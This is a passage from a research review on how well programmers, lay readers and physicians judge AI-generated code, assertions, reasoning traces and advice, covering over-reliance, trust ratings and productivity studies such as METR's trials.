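Links to real code didn't change the ratings, although Johnson and colleagues had expected them to make the tool more trustworthy. Their interviews help to explain why. Six participants said following the data's path to the source lines, or seeing the flagged line, raised their confidence. Two said the marked lines made the work easier but didn't make the assessment more believable. Another trusted the tool on simple warnings but expected it to invent something on hard ones. These counts are rough, since interviewers asked directly about the links and trust in only 11 of the 24 sessions, and the two people who coded the interviews agreed on 46.9% of the passages they both coded.

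The trust rating may also have stayed flat because of the question's wording. Participants rated the statement "I trust the tool's assessment of the vulnerabilities", and that assessment came from the analyser, whichever version of the tool explained it. Half of the warnings were false alarms, and better explanations gave participants no reason to believe the analyser more often, so they may have been right not to report more trust.

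In their review of research on trust, Baltes and colleagues note that fields close to software engineering distinguish appropriate from inappropriate trust. A higher trust rating would have looked like a success for SAFE, but that trust would have been inappropriate if it had led people to accept false alarms. Johnson and colleagues measured trust with that one statement, which can't separate the two kinds.

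In other studies too, programmers' ratings of explanations have not predicted their performance well. In the SAFE team's earlier experiment, 20 students and professionals rated a prototype's explanations at 4.24 out of 6 and an ordinary analyser's at 3.45, but they judged warnings about equally well with both. In an experiment described in *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a model rewrote Python's error messages. Programmers found the new messages more readable, but did not reliably fix more bugs or fix them faster.

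### Programmers accept half of the wrong assertions

An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. Some researchers hope that programmers could check a few model-written assertions instead of reading most of the model-written code, but that only works if programmers can tell correct assertions from wrong ones. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, collected about 720 judgements, enough to measure how well programmers spot errors.

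The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, each saw a series of short Python functions. Each function came with an assertion about its result, written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and participants judged whether the assertion was correct. Half of the assertions were wrong. Most came with a model-written comment in plain English.

One function takes two lists of numbers and returns those that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns a single 1. The wrong assertion built its own list by keeping every number in the first list that was also in the second, so for this example its list had two 1s and it would have rejected the correct result. The assertion also had a condition that seemed to rule out repeats, but this checked the function's result, not the list that the assertion was building. Only 10% of the programmers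 who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

Across all the functions, participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the wrong ones (the over-reliance rate), a discrimination of 23 points. With equal numbers of correct and wrong assertions, about 41% of those they accepted were wrong. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 whether they judged correctly or not.

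The comments did not improve accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Accuracy was 54.3% when a comment left out a condition that the assertion contained and 62.7% without a comment, but accuracy with these incomplete comments was significantly lower only in comparison with exact comments (p = 0.037). Confidence, however, was significantly higher with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99).

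Programmers who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. The extra time may have come after they suspected an error, so the difference doesn't show that people would catch more errors if they slowed down. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. When they believed one was wrong, they usually tried an example on which it would fail, mostly to confirm a doubt they already had.

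### Junior and senior programmers

No experiment seems to compare how often junior and senior developers notice errors planted in code that comes with an explanation. Kaufman and Murali, who come closest, found no evidence that experience, Python skill, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy.

That doesn't show that seniority is useless, because the study included few veterans. Most participants had between one and ten years of programming experience, and their average age was 27. In the mammography experiment, experience made a clear difference only among the most senior radiologists. The programming paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for junior and senior programmers, so we can't tell whether they show a similar pattern.

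*Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that programmers with one year of experience rated model-written explanations of bugs higher on all five scales than those with three years. The more experienced group may have noticed more flaws, but the study collected ratings, not decisions about whether an explanation was right. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), people with less than five years of programming experience debugged clearly better with a model, while more experienced people did somewhat better without one. This suggests that experienced programmers had less to gain from a model, but it doesn't show which group was better at rejecting bad suggestions.

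Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that junior programmers are more at risk of wrongly believing they understand model-written code, because people who know little about a subject tend to overestimate what they know. A programmer who has to change unfamiliar code by hand can't get far without understanding it, but a reviewer who approves a model's change after it has passed the automated tests may think she understands it when she doesn't. The argument is plausible, but Spinellis offers no data on programmers. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research that found errors in model-written code difficult for both novices and experts to detect.

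### Experienced developers misjudge how much AI helped

A developer might judge each of a model's suggestions well and still be wrong about whether using the model was worthwhile. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants were established contributors to large open-source projects, with an average of five years' experience on their project.

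The developers listed 246 real tasks from their projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers forecast that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had read a description of the study, forecast even larger savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

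Tasks that the developers expected to take longer usually did (the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how much AI changed the time a task took, which is hard to see because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed.

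The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. Their expertise apparently let them find much to reject, but they still didn't realize that generating, checking and rejecting suggestions had taken more time than it saved.

The trial was small, and the developers reported their own working times, although screen recordings provided a partial check. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising from large, mature projects to other kinds of programming. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew best, so the same people might have saved time on unfamiliar code.

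### METR's later findings

Models improved quickly after the trial. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result was statistically significant.

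METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the work where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some people ran several AI agents at once, which made their time hard to measure. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say by how much.

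Developers' forecasts in the follow-up may have had some value. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in a forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Developers may have known roughly where AI would help even if they overestimated how much, but the data are too unreliable for this analysis to settle the question.

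METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median reported gains in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may also do different kinds of work.

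The accuracy of these figures is unknown. METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that both asked developers how much AI had helped them and measured the effect on the same people doing real work. Those developers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. The tools have changed so much since then that today's users may well be right to think they are faster, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on their estimates of how much faster.

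### Twice the output and less human review

When models write more of the code, developers have less time to check each change carefully. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it into the program.

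The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of these pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

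| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than these shares did, because the total also grew. Suppose the company used to handle 100 pull requests in a given period, 11 of them without human review. It would now handle 310, about 99 of them without human review, which is about nine times as many.

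The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have had no time to comment, or they may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that they trusted the code more, although studies of AI assistants tend to equate trust with acceptance.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly dropped. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also didn't record which of the approved changes were faulty, so its data aren't enough to calculate an over-reliance rate.

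He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The thinner checking at the company seems to have come from the volume of work rather than from reviewers neglecting AI-written changes.

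Increases in output ranged from 27% for the most junior engineers to 42% for senior engineers, but the differences between seniority levels were not statistically significant. The paper does not break down the reviews by seniority, so it is unclear whether senior reviewers kept up their standards better than junior ones.

The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and pushed staff hard to use them, so other firms may see smaller changes. Public projects show a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when results were weighted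 by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

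## Lay readers are shown a model's reasoning

In most of the studies so far, the readers had training relevant to what they read. To judge how much it helped, we need to know how people without it respond to a model's reasoning. Five experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer a comparison. Four recruited participants online and the fifth recruited university students, and none selected them for professional knowledge of the task.

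### Ten law-school problems

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States ten logical reasoning problems from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One problem quotes Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common, and asks which of five statements is the closest parallel. Participants worked beside a chat window and had to consult the model at least once per problem. They used one of three versions:

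- The answer-only group (187 people) saw GPT-5's answer without any reasoning.
- The summary group (189) saw a short trace summary followed by GPT-5's answer.
- The full-trace group (183) saw the raw reasoning trace of gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, and could then press a button to reveal its answer.

The team picked ten problems on which each of the two models got five right, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored 5.

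| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| How interesting and exciting the AI was (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

People who saw summaries trusted the AI more than those who saw only answers (p = 0.011), but they solved about the same number of problems. This is the cleanest comparison because both groups used GPT-5.

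The full-trace group trusted the AI as much as the summary group did, yet solved 0.7 fewer problems than the answer-only group. Fernandes and colleagues think the long traces led people to rely on the model instead of reasoning for themselves. In written comments, 35% of the full-trace group described the model as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group said they had worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's, compared with 29% of the summary group. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and one participant asked the model to "dumb it down".

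But this group also used a different model and had to press a button to see its answer. Even if both models made the same mistakes, gpt-oss-20b's arguments for them may have been more persuasive. The experiment had no group that worked without a model, so the scores don't show whether the AI helped anyone.

All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, although the team had promised a small bonus for an accurate estimate. The estimates hardly rose with the scores (correlations between 0.07 and 0.10). The experienced developers in METR's study were also wrong about whether AI had made them faster.

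Participants also rated their confidence after each problem, from 0 to 100. The Brier score measures how well such ratings match the results:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. Someone who always chose 0.5 would score 0.25. The answer-only group averaged 0.289, the summary group 0.296 and the full-trace group 0.342, so all three groups would have done better on average by leaving the slider in the middle. This is a slightly harsh test, because the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain" and some people may not have read the midpoint as even odds.

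### Pleasant reading and overconfidence

Fernandes and colleagues explain the overestimates with research on processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Text that is easy and pleasant to read makes readers feel they have understood it. A reader who follows a smooth argument may therefore think she reasoned through the problem herself, when she only read the model's reasoning.

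They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. Seeing either kind of reasoning raised the rating for interest and excitement by 0.45 standard deviations. Among people who saw the same version and gave equal trust ratings, an interest and excitement rating one standard deviation higher went with an overestimate 0.15 standard deviations larger. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.067 standard deviations. Trust had no significant effect once the analysis included interest and excitement.

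The effect is small, about 0.14 of a problem out of ten. The groups' estimates also don't support the idea that pleasant reasoning made people rate themselves more highly. The full-trace group estimated 7.91 on average and the answer-only group 7.92, so the full-trace group's larger overestimate came entirely from its lower scores. The trace may have stopped participants from noticing that they were doing worse, but they may also have guessed "about eight" because they expected a well-known AI to do well.

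Participants estimated their scores before they rated the AI, so those who believed they had done well may have rated it higher for that reason. The rating also covered interest, excitement and novelty, which are not the same as ease of reading, and some of the traces were clearly hard to read.

Surprisingly, people who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while using AI overestimated themselves slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). A reader's claim that she checks a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that she judges her own answers well.

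### A fact that the model did not have

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use what they know after reading a model's reasoning. Their 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula determined how likely each was to be a correct hire:

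score = education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

A higher score made "hire" more likely to be the right decision. Participants didn't know the formula, but they could study ten past decisions. In the first 20 rounds, they and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not see it. For each candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Each correct decision earned $0.075.

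One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw one line of reasoning, and a third saw three. In an example from the paper, the candidate had 1 for education and 3 for experience. The displayed reasoning was that the candidate should be rejected because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and an education score of 4. If that earlier candidate had a personality fit of 1 and the new one has 5, the earlier candidate scores 4 + 3.6 + 1.5 = 9.1 and the new one scores 1 + 3.6 + 7.5 = 12.1. Only the participant can see that the new candidate is better.

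| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra fact | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues call agreement "trust", but it measures reliance. When people and the AI had the same information, showing the AI's reasoning raised agreement by one or two points, though the rise with brief reasoning narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). When people had an extra fact, they rightly agreed with the AI less often, but those who read its reasoning agreed about four points more than those who didn't. The extra fact improved decisions with or without reasoning, but less for people who saw reasoning.

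The loss is modest, since 3.2 points over 20 decisions is about two-thirds of one decision per person. A smaller gain also doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions at the end. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was sensible, so some of the shortfall could come from that higher starting point. The agreement figures combine right and wrong recommendations, so they don't give an over-reliance rate.

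The displayed text was less like a raw trace than the title suggests. A language model had rewritten Gemini's reasoning, with instructions to give three reasons supporting the decision. For the brief version, it was also told to avoid conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Chen and colleagues note that models' reasoning naturally contains inconsistency and signs of doubt, much of which the rewriting would have removed. An unedited trace that wavered between hiring and rejecting might have been less persuasive.

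More reasoning did not produce more agreement, although older research on persuasion found that longer arguments are usually more persuasive. Similarly, people in the LSAT experiment trusted the AI equally whether they saw a summary or a full trace. Seeing some reasoning seems to matter more than how much of it people see.

The LSAT experiment found no clear harm from summaries, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss of the size that Chen and colleagues found. On the ten-problem test, the summary group solved an average of 0.07 fewer problems than the answer-only group. The spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.37 fewer to 0.23 more, or from 3.7 percentage points worse to 2.3 better. The tasks also differed, since nobody gave the LSAT participants a fact that the model lacked.

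### Private knowledge as a stand-in for expertise

An expert often has information that a model doesn't. A doctor has seen how the patient walks into the room, and a developer knows why a colleague wrote a strange line of code. The hiring experiment reproduces that situation with ordinary people. It avoids a problem with comparing experts and novices, who also differ in age, schooling, confidence and much else. The same people made decisions with and without a fact the model lacked, and the researchers set exactly how much that fact was worth.

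But the experiment leaves out most of what makes someone an expert. The participants received one number, with training that stressed its importance, just before they needed it. They did not have to recognise that it was relevant or interpret it, as a doctor must with a patient's gait. They also knew what the AI was missing, while a doctor often can't be sure what a model has taken into account. The displayed reasoning was mostly a fair inference from two scores, so the task did not test whether people could find a false step in the argument itself. A specialist who knows that heparin comes before surgery can find such a step.

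Chen and colleagues suggest that real experts might resist the AI more than the participants did, because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or might be more easily persuaded when the reasoning uses the authoritative jargon of their field. About 60% of the participants had some hiring experience, but they had little chance to use it because the formula was artificial.

### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

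In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in the reasoning for a fact-checking task, which the LSAT and hiring experiments had not done. Their 68 online participants each read six answers to factual questions, with step-by-step explanations. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Both the sound and the flawed explanation correctly concluded that it is not, but the sound one placed Miami in Florida and the flawed one began by placing it in California. Some explanations also ended with a confident sentence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", or a hesitant one.

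| | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound explanation | 4.09 | 94% |
| Flawed explanation | 3.81 | 86% |
| Confident sentence | 4.14 | 96% |
| No such sentence | 3.97 | 91% |
| Hesitant sentence | 3.75 | 84% |

People noticed flaws, but a sentence with no evidence changed acceptance by 12 points, more than a planted error did. It made little difference whether the explanation appeared at once, after a delay or at the press of a button.

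If the other questions were like the one about Miami, every answer was right, and the people who rejected answers because of a bad explanation were mistaken. The experiment therefore shows that lay readers respond to the quality of the reasoning, but not that this helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Sun and colleagues also write that flawed explanations reduced trust more than showing none, but no version of the experiment left out the explanation.

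A larger experiment reached a different result about confident wording. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers one moral judgement each about a scene described in a picture and a short text. Each judgement came with reasoning by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. They also varied the wording, from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "without doubt".

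| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Confident wording barely changed trust or agreement, but it made people less likely to notice errors. It lowered the odds of reporting one by about 39% compared with neutral wording, which would reduce a detection rate of 40% to about 29%. In the fact-checking study, confidence did change trust and acceptance.

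The studies' designs probably explain much of this. A question about Miami has a settled answer, and a reader who isn't sure of it may take the model's confidence as a clue. On a moral question, people have their own views, and Park and colleagues found that trust correlated strongly (0.82) with agreement with the model's verdict. Their participants also saw only one kind of wording, while the fact-checkers saw all three and could compare them. Park and colleagues also asked whether the reasoning contained an error before asking about trust, which may have made participants more critical.

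Missing steps were the hardest flaw to spot, even though the readers had just been asked to look for one. A reader has to know what belongs in a gap to notice it. The mathematicians who refereed proofs at Harvard had that advantage because they could tell which step ought to be difficult.

### Six ways to set out the reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5 answer questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, using a different prompt for each format, and showed 50 students the visible output rather than raw traces. For the error-finding task, they planted one mistake in some of the texts and left the others correct.

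| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Errors noticed | False alarms on correct texts | Right step identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no reasoning requested | 3 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Step by step | 11 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Majority vote of five attempts | 0 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
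| General template, then solution | 7 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that students preferred elaborate formats but checked the reasoning better with plain step-by-step text. The evidence for this is uneven. Students noticed almost every error in every format, though slightly fewer with step-by-step text than with any other. Step-by-step text led to fewer false alarms than the series of smaller questions, but by only three responses. The clearest difference is in finding the faulty step, which students did in 21 of 22 cases with step-by-step text and 12 of 21 with a plan. Even on this measure, preferences sometimes matched performance. Students most often said the series of smaller questions made errors easiest to see, and with it they found the right step in 19 of 21 cases.

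The students also said they would rely on step-by-step text more than on a direct answer (4.04 against 3.32 out of 5). Lim and colleagues present this as evidence on whether trust matches quality, but all the texts in that part of the study were correct, so the higher rating was deserved and doesn't show whether the students would have trusted a wrong answer less.

These students noticed more than 90% of the errors, far more than the people who read moral judgements. They could have solved many of the arithmetic problems themselves, and they saw the same problem in all six formats, some with a mistake and some without. A number that differed between two versions would have revealed the mistake. Moral judgements can't be checked in these ways, and each reader saw only one.

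The choice of model probably doesn't explain that gap, because researchers planted the errors in both experiments. It could more plausibly explain the low scores of the LSAT participants who read full traces, because only they used gpt-oss-20b. Fernandes and colleagues propose a follow-up that would show one group a model's full traces and another group summaries of the same traces.

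## Readers with and without the knowledge judge the same output

Separate experiments on experts and lay readers are hard to compare because the tasks, the models and the share of wrong answers all differ. A fairer comparison gives the same output to people who know the subject and people who don't. Palod and colleagues partly did this by asking high-school graduates how familiar they were with each exam problem before showing them DeepSeek-R1's answer. Several medical teams have given the same answers to clinicians and to patients or relatives. The readers in these medical studies saw only finished answers, so their ratings are not evidence about reasoning traces.

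### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each person judged eight answers to problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, four of them right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants received $3.00, plus $0.25 for each correct judgement.

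The team randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 25, which differed in what came with the answer:

- The answer-only group saw no reasoning.
- The trace group saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- The summary group saw a version of the trace that another model had cut to under 250 words.
- The one-sided group saw an argument that the answer was right, which a model wrote from the problem and the answer alone.
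- The two-sided group saw reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2, or about 0.47, from four options. In its trace, R1 used a symmetry between positive and negative x to remove eˣ, wrote that this might not be valid, checked it, and then worked out the simpler integral that remained. The trace is roughly 600 words long and takes about two and a half minutes to read, which is about as long as the researchers expected participants to need for a whole problem.

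Someone comfortable with calculus could skip all of it. On this range, x² cos x is at most about 0.55, and dividing it by 1 + eˣ makes it smaller, so the area under the curve must be less than 0.55 × π, or about 1.7. The other three options are greater than 4, so the first must be right.

### The paper's summary and its tables

Palod and colleagues' own figures don't support two of their claims. The first is that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. The second is that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The first two columns below come from the paper, and the other two are calculated from them.

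| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 21.0 points |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 20.8 points |

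People who saw the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided group did. The paper's discussion warns that traces create false trust, but the trace group had less of it than the answer-only group. The paper also states that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, but the summary group did so too.

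The paper's warning is partly justified, because the trace group still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The trace did not help people reject wrong answers, though the two-sided argument may have helped a little.

The trace group judged as many answers correctly as the two-sided group. But if R1 had been right nine times in ten and acceptance rates had stayed the same, the trace group would have judged 72% correctly and the two-sided group 66%.

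Participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of cases and the trace in 56.5%. The model that wrote the one-sided argument never saw R1's reasoning, so participants could not have learned from that argument how R1 reached its answer.

### How much could be chance

All these differences come from small groups. The published percentages imply that the trace group judged 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the answer-only group 96 of each. The standard error of the difference between two shares is:

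standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

For the right answers, this gives a standard error of 6.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 14.6-point rise runs from about 1.6 to 27.6 points. Each person made four judgements, and as in the trial of physicians in Pakistan, one person's judgements are not independent, so this interval is too narrow. If the correlation between one person's judgements were 0.2, the interval would be √(1 + 3 × 0.2), or about 1.26, times as wide and would include zero.

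For the wrong answers, the difference was almost exactly zero, but the interval runs from about 14 points lower to 14 points higher. The trace might therefore considerably increase over-reliance, as the authors fear, or considerably reduce it. A study would need each group to judge about 390 wrong answers, four times as many as these groups did, to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point change.

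The study's figures suggest that traces help people judge answers, but they don't establish it. The study gives even less support to the claim that traces merely persuade.

### Readers who said they knew the answer

Before seeing R1's answer to each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The paper reports how often they judged R1's answer correctly in each case.

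Its table gives only percentages, but the counts can be worked out. For example, among people who saw the trace and said they knew the answer, 63.6% of judgements were correct and false trust was 33.3%. Given the group's totals, those figures fit 7 correct judgements out of 11, with 3 wrong answers among the 9 accepted.

| Reader's claim | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
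| Knew the answer | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 7 of 11 (63.6%) | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) | 8 of 13 (61.5%) |
| Might solve it | 46 of 97 (47.4%) | 58 of 94 (61.7%) | 43 of 83 (51.8%) | 64 of 105 (61.0%) | 57 of 89 (64.0%) |
| Could not solve it | 28 of 60 (46.7%) | 56 of 95 (58.9%) | 53 of 93 (57.0%) | 42 of 82 (51.2%) | 51 of 90 (56.7%) |

Readers who knew the answer judged less accurately with the trace, while everyone else judged more accurately. The evidence for harm is weak, because it consists of 11 judgements that may have come from as few as two people. Two more correct judgements would have put the trace group at 82%, slightly above the answer-only group. If the harm is real, it is important, because it means a persuasive trace can lead knowledgeable people to abandon a correct judgement.

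There is better evidence that the trace helped the other readers. Those who could not solve the problem judged correctly 12 percentage points more often with the trace, but the interval runs from about 4 points worse to 28 points better. Together with the readers who might have solved it, they judged correctly 47% of the time without the trace and 60% with it.

Before seeing any reasoning, the answer-only group claimed to know the answer in 18% of cases and the trace group in 6%. Random assignment seems to have put more knowledgeable or more confident people in the answer-only group. This would have made the trace look less useful in the overall results than it was.

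### What the claim to know measures

Adding the five groups together gives enough judgements to compare the three kinds of reader, though it mixes the formats.

| Reader's claim | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 45 of 51 (88%) | 18 of 45 (40%) | 48 points |
| Might solve it | 158 of 244 (65%) | 114 of 224 (51%) | 14 points |
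| Could not solve it | 135 of 197 (69%) | 128 of 223 (57%) | 11 points |

Readers who said they knew the answer were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they still accepted 40% of the wrong answers, which anyone who really knew the answer would have rejected. Some of them must have been mistaken about what they knew, or have let R1 change their minds, so saying they knew the answer reflected confidence as well as knowledge.

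Palod and colleagues could separate readers who knew the answer from those who only claimed to. They asked the readers who claimed to know the answer, and only those readers, to choose their own before seeing R1's. But the published results group readers by their claim, whether or not they chose correctly. Choosing first may also have protected these readers from being swayed by R1's answer, as it seems to have protected the physicians who diagnosed skin diseases.

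Even a perfect measure of who knew the answer would be a poor substitute for professional training. A reader who can solve a problem at once doesn't need the trace, so her judgments can't show whether expertise helps people find a bad step in it. Readers who might have solved the problem with more time are more like an expert facing a hard case, because they probably recognised the methods and could follow the argument. Among these readers, those who saw the trace accepted 79% of right answers, compared with 50% for those who didn't, but both groups accepted 26 of 47 wrong ones. If they could follow the argument, it didn't help them find its mistakes. They were high-school graduates with a few minutes for each problem, though, and an engineer might do better.

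### Physicians who had the right answer

Researchers can measure knowledge more reliably by asking people to answer without help. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 pairs of answers that physicians gave to the same cases with and without a model's help. When the physician's answer was wrong and the model's was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept their answer 64.6% of the time (interval 51.0% to 78.4%).

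These physicians had shown they could reach the right diagnosis or decision, yet they gave up about a third of their correct answers after bad advice. This is stronger evidence than the claims of Palod and colleagues' readers, because it doesn't depend on what people think they know. Some of the correct answers may still have been guesses, which are easier to give up than firm conclusions.

The physicians' resistance depended heavily on whether the advice came with a supporting citation.

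| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 92% | 35% |

When advice came without a citation, the physicians almost always kept a right answer, but they also ignored most of the good advice they needed. When it came with one, they followed most of it, good or bad. As with the rationales that the ten radiology readers saw, they may have followed the better-supported advice because it was also more plausible. Still, physicians who already had the right answer often gave it up for a wrong one that seemed well supported.

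### Dermatologists and patients read about hives

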